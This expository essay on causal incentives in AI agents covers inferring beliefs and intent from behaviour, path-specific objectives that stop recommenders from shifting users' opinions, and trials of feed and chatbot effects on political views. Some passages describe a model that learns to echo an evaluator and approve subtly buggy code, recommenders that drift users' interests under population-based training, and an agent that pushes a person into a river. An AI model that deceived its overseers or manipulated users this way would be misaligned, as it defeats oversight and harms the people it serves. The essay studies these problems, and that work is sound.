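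The running example shows how choices can reveal causal knowledge. Suppose a tester makes the opinions of a randomly chosen share m of users extreme and everyone else's moderate, then tells the recommender m. The inert post then earns 0.4 − 0.2m clicks per user and the polarising post earns 0.3 + 0.5m. An optimal recommender switches to the polarising post when m passes 1/7, because switching anywhere else would lose clicks for some values of m. A tester who sees it switch there can infer that extreme users' preference for the polarising post is six times as strong as moderate users' preference for the inert one.

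In this example, the post has no effect on opinions because the tester has fixed them. The theorem similarly assumes that the agent's decision affects its utility directly and not through other variables in the environment. That excludes an ordinary recommender, whose posts can affect opinions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers agents that change their surroundings over many steps. It shows that if an agent can reliably achieve a wide enough range of long-term goals, its policy contains a model of how likely each next state is after each action. An agent that optimizes only for immediate results need not have learned such a model.

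Both theorems recover knowledge about interventions, but they could not recover how an individual's outcomes under different interventions are related, because an agent can be optimal without knowing this. A policy's expected utility depends only on what happens when the agent follows that policy. For any given policy, Models 1 and 2 from the first section predict the same expected number of clicks, even in environments where testers set the post or the opinion. A recommender that uses the wrong model therefore loses no clicks on average, so training never corrects the mistake.

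*General agents contain world models* raises the possibility of an "agential version" of the causal hierarchy, in which more general abilities require more causal knowledge. An ability would require knowledge of the pairing only if the agent's score depended on the pairing. Its trainers could calculate such a score in a simulator, or for counterfactuals that special experiments can sample, but not for the share of real users that a post makes extreme.

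### Predicting an agent from its past choices

Observers might also try to infer an agent's beliefs from its behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much this can reveal. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to some causal model, and that the model correctly predicts the outcome of each decision in the training environment. The observers see those outcomes but not the model.

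In Bellot and colleagues' main example, an AI chooses between treatments A and B. About 40% of patients have a particular blood pressure, at which A works for all of them and B for half. Hospitals then want to use the AI for patients taking a second drug that brings everyone's blood pressure to that level. The data don't show how the other 60% would respond to the treatments at that level. The AI could therefore believe that A will work for anywhere between 40% and 100% of the new patients, and B for between 20% and 80%. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that fit all the data, one in which A works for 80% of the new patients and B for 20%, and another in which A works for 40% and B for 80%.

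With no other information about the patient, the general rule is that observers can rule out a decision d* if and only if there is another decision d for which

P_d(success and z) > P_d*(success and z) + 1 − P_d*(z)

where z is the condition that the new setting imposes on everyone. If 90% of patients had already been at the new blood pressure, with the same success rates, A would work for at least 90% and B for at most 55%. Observers could then be sure that the AI would not choose B.

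Watching the agent in more environments can only help. But if the agent learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, not what, its past behaviour rules out nothing. Predictions are also weaker if the agent has learned to pursue a proxy for success. In the original example, the agent might believe that A is worse than B by at most 0.4. If the agent counts only 90% of true successes as successes, the limit that Bellot and colleagues calculate rises to 0.64.

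A trial of the second drug would remove most of this uncertainty, because the missing facts are at the intervention level. Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent's beliefs about fairness. They measure unfairness by how much one group's average utility would change if its members had belonged to another group, and prove that observing the agent's behaviour does not usefully narrow down what it believes this change would be. If utility runs from 0 to 1 and the group's average is 0.6, the agent could believe the change is anything from −0.6 to 0.4.

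That result assumes that nobody has experimented with group membership. With results from such an experiment, we could use the averaging argument from the first section to determine the change, provided there are only two groups and the observers' other information is about things that membership does not affect. Such an experiment is impossible for race, although testers can randomly assign the name on a CV.

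Beliefs about harm are harder to infer from behaviour. Bellot and colleagues use the counterfactual definition of harm discussed earlier, and prove that an agent's behaviour bounds its beliefs about harm but does not determine them. Their printed formula bounds the share of people who would do well under either decision. Their definition of harm instead gives the bounds in the first section, which put the harm of the polarising post between 0.2 and 0.3. A recommender that knows the effects of both posts perfectly could believe any figure in that range, and its choice of posts would not reveal which.

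### What the agent intends

Some definitions deliberately refer to an agent's beliefs. Whether a person intended to hurt someone depends on what that person expected to happen, even if the expectation was mistaken. In Carey's explanation, an agent intends to influence an outcome if that influence is the reason its policy is optimal.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, make this precise. Suppose an agent chose action a because it expected more utility from a than from a′. In the simplest case, the agent intended to affect X if

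E[U(a)] ≤ E[U(a′, X(a))]

where both averages use the agent's own beliefs about causes and noise. The right-hand side is the utility of a′ if X turned out as it would have under a. If the condition holds, the agent would have been at least as satisfied with a′ provided somebody guaranteed X. *The Reasons that Agents Act* builds on the same comparison.

The bluffing game described earlier fits this definition. A weak agent that defends earns 2 because its opponent does not attack. If the opponent were certain not to attack, the agent could retreat and earn 3, so it intended to prevent the attack. The rules of the game determine the opponent's reaction, so anyone can calculate both payoffs.

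The recommender is a harder case, because U(a′, X(a)) combines two courses of events for the same user. It represents the clicks the inert post would get if opinions were as the polarising post would have left them. With independent noise, this is the 0.34 calculated earlier, which is less than the 0.45 the polarising post gets. By this definition, the recommender does not intend to make users extreme, although it has a control incentive on their opinions. Even if those users were certain to become extreme anyway, it would still show the polarising post, because extreme users click on it.

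Different beliefs about the noise can reverse the verdict. Suppose the user types are the same as in Model 1, but the "follows" users would click on the inert post 90% of the time if extreme and never if moderate. The "never" users would click on it about 51% of the time if moderate and never if extreme, and the "always" users keep their rates of 20% if extreme and 40% if moderate. Every experiment that sets the post, the opinion or both gives the same results as before. But the inert post would earn 0.02 + 0.18 + 0.36 = 0.56 if users held the opinions they would have after seeing the polarising post. Since 0.56 is above 0.45, a recommender with these beliefs would intend to make users extreme.

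If intent is defined by the agent's beliefs, it no longer matters which description of the users is true. The question of intent has a definite answer if the agent's model includes a pairing. But the theorems about capable agents give no reason to expect that it does, since the recommender can maximise clicks without one. Even if the model includes a pairing, someone still has to find out what it is, and observing ordinary use isn't enough because two recommenders with different pairings would show the same posts.

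The definition suggests a behavioural test in which testers guarantee the outcome and see whether the agent changes its decision. *The Reasons that Agents Act* uses this approach to infer the intentions of reinforcement-learning agents and language models from their behaviour. With a language model, testers can describe a situation in which the outcome will happen anyway, which is much easier than bringing it about.

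But the wording affects what such a test measures. If testers tell the model that a random 30% of users will be extreme whatever it shows, it can work out its answer from average click rates, so the test is for a population-level version of intent that experiments can inform. If they instead tell it that the users whom the polarising post would have made extreme will become extreme anyway, it has to supply its own pairing. With either wording, the test is informative only if the model accepts the description and answers as it would actually act.

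### Asking the agent what it believes

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues define deception as intentionally causing someone to believe something false that the deceiver does not believe. To apply this definition to a language model, testers need to know what the model believes as well as what it intends.

Developers could ask the agent for the missing counterfactual, but training a model to answer honestly is difficult. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call an answer honest if it is the value that the agent's own model makes most probable, given what the agent observes. Developers can't see that model, so they reward answers that an evaluator judges correct. An agent could earn the same reward by predicting the evaluator's judgement. For example, an agent that checks code might learn to report what a human engineer would conclude, and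 so approve code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

Friedl and colleagues prove that this can happen even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. It is enough that the evaluator would be wrong in some other situation and that the training method does not favour any agent over others that perform equally well in training. If the evaluator does make mistakes in training, and the agent can learn to predict them, then every agent that maximises its reward will repeat the evaluator's opinion instead of giving its own.

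These theorems concern the values of variables, such as whether a piece of code is correct. To ask whether a user who saw the polarising post would have stayed moderate after seeing the inert one, we would have to add O(inert) to the model as another variable. Somebody may eventually find a bug in the code, which developers can then use as a training example, but nobody will ever observe O(inert) for this user. An evaluator who assumes that there are no contrarians will reward answers that assume the same, so training would teach the agent that assumption.

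The impossibility result covers only training methods that depend on the agent's behaviour. Researchers could instead try to read beliefs from the network's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. If they have the weights, the prompt and the random numbers, they can test simple counterfactual claims about these activations by rerunning the same computation with one activation changed and checking whether the output changes. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that counterfactual claims about activations are "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision", which is too pessimistic for these simple claims.

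Establishing what an activation represents is much harder. Joshi and colleagues point out that a pattern that predicts refusal may encode something else that usually accompanies refusal. If sentiment and topic always change together in the examples, researchers can't tell which of them a pattern encodes. To find a model's belief about how O(inert) and O(polar) go together, they would want examples labelled with both opinions for the same user. They could make such examples with simulated users, whose programmers chose the pairing, but they would have to assume that the model represents real users in the same way.

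## Whether an inaccurate counterfactual still makes the agent safe

If neither a simulator nor the agent's own model can supply the right counterfactual, Farquhar and colleagues think a wrong one would be good enough, up to a point. They accept that experiments cannot identify their path-specific objective and that their estimates of how the delicate state would evolve by default will sometimes be inaccurate. But all of those estimates, accurate or not, remove the control incentive.

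A forecast of the delicate state breaks the path to that state as long as the agent's action cannot affect the forecast. The forecast can be the real default course, a rough guess or a random number. In the running example, the designer could assume that every user is moderate or that 60% are extreme, and the recommender would have no control incentive on opinion in either case.

This guarantee concerns what training rewards, not what happens to users. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out that removing an incentive for a behaviour does not prohibit the behaviour, which may still occur incidentally. Removing an incentive to change people's preferences also does not give the agent an incentive to preserve them. Krueger and colleagues often prefer this, because people should be free to change their minds when they meet a good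 argument.

### Stability

Farquhar and colleagues can infer a good outcome from a missing incentive only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which can be taken apart by pressing the right spots but survives fumbling and even use as a mallet. They also borrow a distinction from computer security between withstanding accidents and withstanding attacks. For example, making people type out a command before they delete their files prevents accidents but does not stop an intruder. Path-specific objectives suit states with this kind of protection.

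Political opinions might qualify as stable, they suggest, because most people can think critically and already face influences from many directions. But if an agent can harm a state deliberately, then some sequence of actions harms it, and the agent could take those same actions for an unrelated reason. Whether a state is stable therefore depends on what the agent is likely to do. A single example of ordinary behaviour with bad results can refute a claim of stability, but how to prove one is an open problem.

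### The barging task

Farquhar and colleagues' first experiment is a small task in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short route beside a river.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | reward 1, task ends | reward 1, task ends |
| Take the short way | nothing happens | reward 10, task ends |
| Barge | person falls in the river, reward 0 | nothing happens |

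An ordinary agent barges, takes the short way and earns 10. Farquhar and colleagues also calculate a corrected return that subtracts 11 for barging, to represent what the designers want, which gives this agent −1. The path-specific agent plans as if the person will stay where they are now. This makes the short way look useless, so the agent takes the long way and scores 1 on both measures.

In a second version, the path-specific agent has a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. Sometimes it accidentally pushes the person into the river, then takes the short way because the person is already in the water. Its average reward is 1.43, and its corrected return is 0.9. The correction subtracts 11 for each push, so the difference of 0.53 implies that the agent pushes the person into the river in about 5% of episodes. An agent that made the same mistakes but always took the long way afterwards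 would have a corrected return of only 0.47.

But this protection is weak. The path-specific agent plans as if barging does not move the person, so barging first and then taking the long way also scores 1. The agent avoids barging only if delay lowers the score or the tie happens to break the other way. If barging earned even a small reward of its own, the agent would push the person into the river, despite having no incentive to get them there.

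### Drift in a simulated recommender

The second experiment uses a simulation that Krueger and colleagues designed, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who click on an article become more likely to return, and every type of user becomes more interested in whatever the recommender shows it. Farquhar and colleagues treat users' interests as delicate, but not their loyalty, because they see nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service.

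Each recommender learns only to predict the next click, so it should have no incentive to make users easier to predict. But every ten steps, an outer process called population-based training replaces the worst recommenders with copies of the best, which favours those whose users have become easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues found that adding this process made users' interests drift faster and further, though only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%.

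Farquhar and colleagues changed the score used to choose which recommenders to copy. They calculated it with interests set by the fixed state, the policy baseline or the state baseline described earlier.

Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three baselines reduced the drift by similar amounts, though the policy baseline reduced it slightly more. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. These results support the claim that the baseline need not be accurate, at least for reducing the part of the drift that the incentive causes.

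The rest of the drift remained because the simulated users come to like whatever they see, even when a recommender picks articles at random. An accurate recommender changes their interests faster because it keeps showing each user the same topics. Real users may behave similarly. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, a 2025 paper that models opinion drift, cites evidence that people tend to follow recommendations closely even when these are random. Farquhar and colleagues could not say how much harm the remaining drift did because they did not know what interests users ought to have.

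Krueger and colleagues' own remedy is context swapping, the swapping of user groups described earlier. In two simple tests, it reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without the outer process, although some small populations still showed it up to 20% of the time. It did not work well when Farquhar and colleagues tried it in the recommender simulation. Users' interests drifted less at first, because the constant changes slowed learning. By the end they had drifted more, because seeing many groups of users had made the recommenders more accurate, and accuracy causes drift.

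### Influence without an incentive

Armstrong and Gorman argue in *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) that an agent can shift a variable systematically even after the designer has removed its incentive to do so. In their example, a mobile game matches new players against stronger opponents with expensive weapons. The new player loses, decides the weapon made the difference, and buys one. To stop this, the designer rewards the AI for the purchases players would make if their ranking of the weapons had not changed.

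Suppose the opponent can carry either a plain longsword or a flashy sword that costs more and is no better. The player learns the same thing about sword fighting whichever sword the opponent carries. A player with the original ranking would buy the cheaper sword, so the AI has no reason to show off the expensive one.

If the flashy sword is replaced with a flashy mace, watching it in use teaches the player how to fight with a mace and also makes them overrate it. The AI has to predict what a player with the new skill and the old ranking would buy, but no such player appears in its data. The data are consistent with either the ranking or the skill driving purchases. If the AI concludes that the ranking drives them, the remedy works. If it concludes that the skill does, it will expect the mace to sell at the old ranking too and will keep showing it. If the data do include a few unusual players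 with this combination, such as an artist who doesn't care about a weapon's power but likes the look of the mace, the AI may base its treatment of everyone on them.

An experiment could supply the missing data by teaching players to use the mace while convincing them that the weapons are equally good, so this gap is at the intervention level, unlike the pairing of one person's outcomes under two actions. The running example does not have this gap, because most users stay moderate after the polarising post and the platform can count their clicks. If the post made everybody extreme, the platform would have to guess how often users who stayed moderate would click.

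The *Agent Incentives* team agreed that an agent can still influence a variable it has no control incentive on, and said they had added "instrumental" to the name to distinguish these incentives from side effects. Armstrong replied that the danger was greater, since the agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose.

In one of Krueger and colleagues' tests, a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating adds a full point to the next one. A learner that maximizes only the current round's reward should defect. However, a Q-learner that mostly repeats its last action ends up comparing defection after defection, which earns −0.5, with cooperation after cooperation, which earns 0. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, giving up current reward for future reward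 even though its objective gave future reward no weight.

Holtman, commenting on Armstrong and Gorman's post, described a case where the remedy does help. A site suggests five posts in turn, and users leave as soon as they decline one. They follow a link to a cat post half the time and a link to a panda post 40% of the time, but anyone who reads a panda post becomes interested enough to follow every later panda link. Five panda posts therefore get 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks on average, while five cat posts get 0.97. If the recommender calculates clicks as though interests stayed at their original level, the panda posts get only 0.66, so it shows cats. Holtman accepted that if every available post changes opinions, opinions will change whatever the recommender chooses. Armstrong replied that he and Holtman mainly agreed.

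Holtman also suggested holding the player's skill fixed along with the ranking. This would solve the problem with the mace, but each variable the designer holds fixed makes the AI less able to pursue purchases. If the designer held enough variables fixed, picking opponents at random would be simpler.

For Farquhar and colleagues, the objection describes a kind of instability. The content that someone already finds most interesting may also be the content that would radicalise them. Suppose that moderate users in the running example click on the polarising post 45% of the time instead of 30%. With opinions as the inert post would have left them, and with independent noise, the polarising post scores

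0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.485

against 0.38 for the inert post. The recommender has no control incentive on opinion, but it shows the polarising post anyway, and the share of extreme users rises from 10% to 30%, exactly as it did when the recommender was maximising clicks.

### What a wrong baseline costs

A wrong baseline still removes the incentive, but it can change which action scores best. In the last section, a recommender with access to the share of users who were extreme switched to the polarising post when that share passed 1/7, or about 14%. The same threshold applies to the share that the designer assumes will be extreme by default. The true default share is 10%, and the recommender still makes the right choice if the designer assumes 0% or 14%. If the designer assumes 20%, the inert post scores 0.36 and the polarising post scores 0.40, so the recommender shows the polarising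 post and 20 more users in every hundred end up extreme.

Other errors reduce clicks without protecting anyone. Suppose an election campaign makes 60% of users extreme whichever post they see, but the designer's counterfactual still assumes the old level of 10%. The recommender shows the inert post and gets 0.28 clicks per user. The polarising post would have got 0.60, and users' opinions would have been the same.

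The barging task has a worse case, in which the agent acts as if a false world were true. Suppose the designer's baseline puts the person in the river when they are standing on the path. The short way looks worth 10, so the agent could keep trying it forever, with no effect, and earn nothing. Barging also looks harmless, since the baseline has nobody on the path to push. Unless delay is penalized, the agent has no reason to prefer trying the short way again over barging first. If it barges, the path opens and its corrected return is −1, whereas with an accurate baseline it would have scored 1.

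A designer who cares about behaviour therefore needs some accuracy, though often not much. The designer can work out how far the baseline could be wrong before the best action changes, then check whether the true baseline lies within that range. For the recommender, this means confirming that fewer than 14% of users are extreme after the inert post, which an ordinary trial can do.

### Testing whether opinions are stable

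The most direct test of stability would be to randomly assign users either a recommender trained on the path-specific objective or no recommender, and compare the two groups' opinions later. Recent trials of recommenders and language models make different comparisons, but they show what such a test would have to include.

A test of whether a recommender changes users' views would have to switch it on for new users as well as off for existing ones. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off for people who already used it had no comparable effect,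 and an earlier study that switched the algorithm off on Facebook and Instagram found no political effects either. On X, this is probably because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. A test that only switched the algorithm off would therefore have wrongly suggested that it had not changed users' views. The trial does not show whether the feed's training rewarded the shift, so the shift could be a side effect or the result of an incentive.

 

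An average effect of zero also doesn't rule out large effects on individuals. Among the users who started on the algorithmic feed, 41.0% of those who kept it and 40.2% of those who switched it off had a negative view of Ukraine's president. By the bounds in the first section, and ignoring sampling error, switching it off could have changed the views of anywhere from 1% to 81% of these users.

Measuring opinions beforehand can narrow such a range. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people in the UK talk aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes on whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. A control group recorded their own views instead. The control group's opinions before and after had a correlation of 0.94, so over ten minutes a person's first answer is a good guide to the individual counterfactual, which is what they would have said without the conversation.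 Over months it would not be, because opinions also change for other reasons.

In the same experiment, even with no assigned stance, the model moved people 0.37 points towards the view that feminism had not gone far enough, on an 11-point scale, compared with the control group. When told to maintain that feminism had gone too far, it moved them 0.38 points the other way. Some of the first shift may come from discussing the subject at length, which the control group did not do.

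People's resistance to deliberate influence is indirect evidence that their views are stable. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran a trial with 3,160 people. Some used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved views by 0.36. If weeks of intentional hints do so little, accidental ones should usually do less. But the subject never came up for 40% of the people in the stealth group. Since every group used a chatbot, the trial also could not detect any influence that an ordinary chatbot has on all its users.

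Tests also need to run for long enough. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that slanted recommendations on an imitation of YouTube had no detectable polarising effect, but participants watched for an average of only 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. Longer trials can detect effects that arise when the recommender learns from its users' reactions. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a short-video platform that reminded people to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75%, and the effect continued for weeks after the experiment because users' responses to the reminders had changed what the algorithm recommended.

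Even a long trial can miss changes that affect both groups. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn from ranking which posts spread, and so change what they write for everyone. Assigning whole communities to different recommenders would capture more of this effect than assigning individuals. Large platforms have enough users to do this. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, a 2025 study of Netflix, varied recommendations across eight groups of about a million people each for five weeks.

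Finally, the designer has to decide which changes count as harm. *DeliberationBench* (2026) offers one standard for language models. It compares how people's views change after they discuss a policy with a model with how views changed in earlier deliberative polls, where people discussed the issues in an organised setting. A recommender's designer could likewise treat a shift as acceptable if it resembles the result of informed discussion. The designer would need to repeat the trial for each new recommender, since a more accurate one may shift opinions that an earlier one did not.
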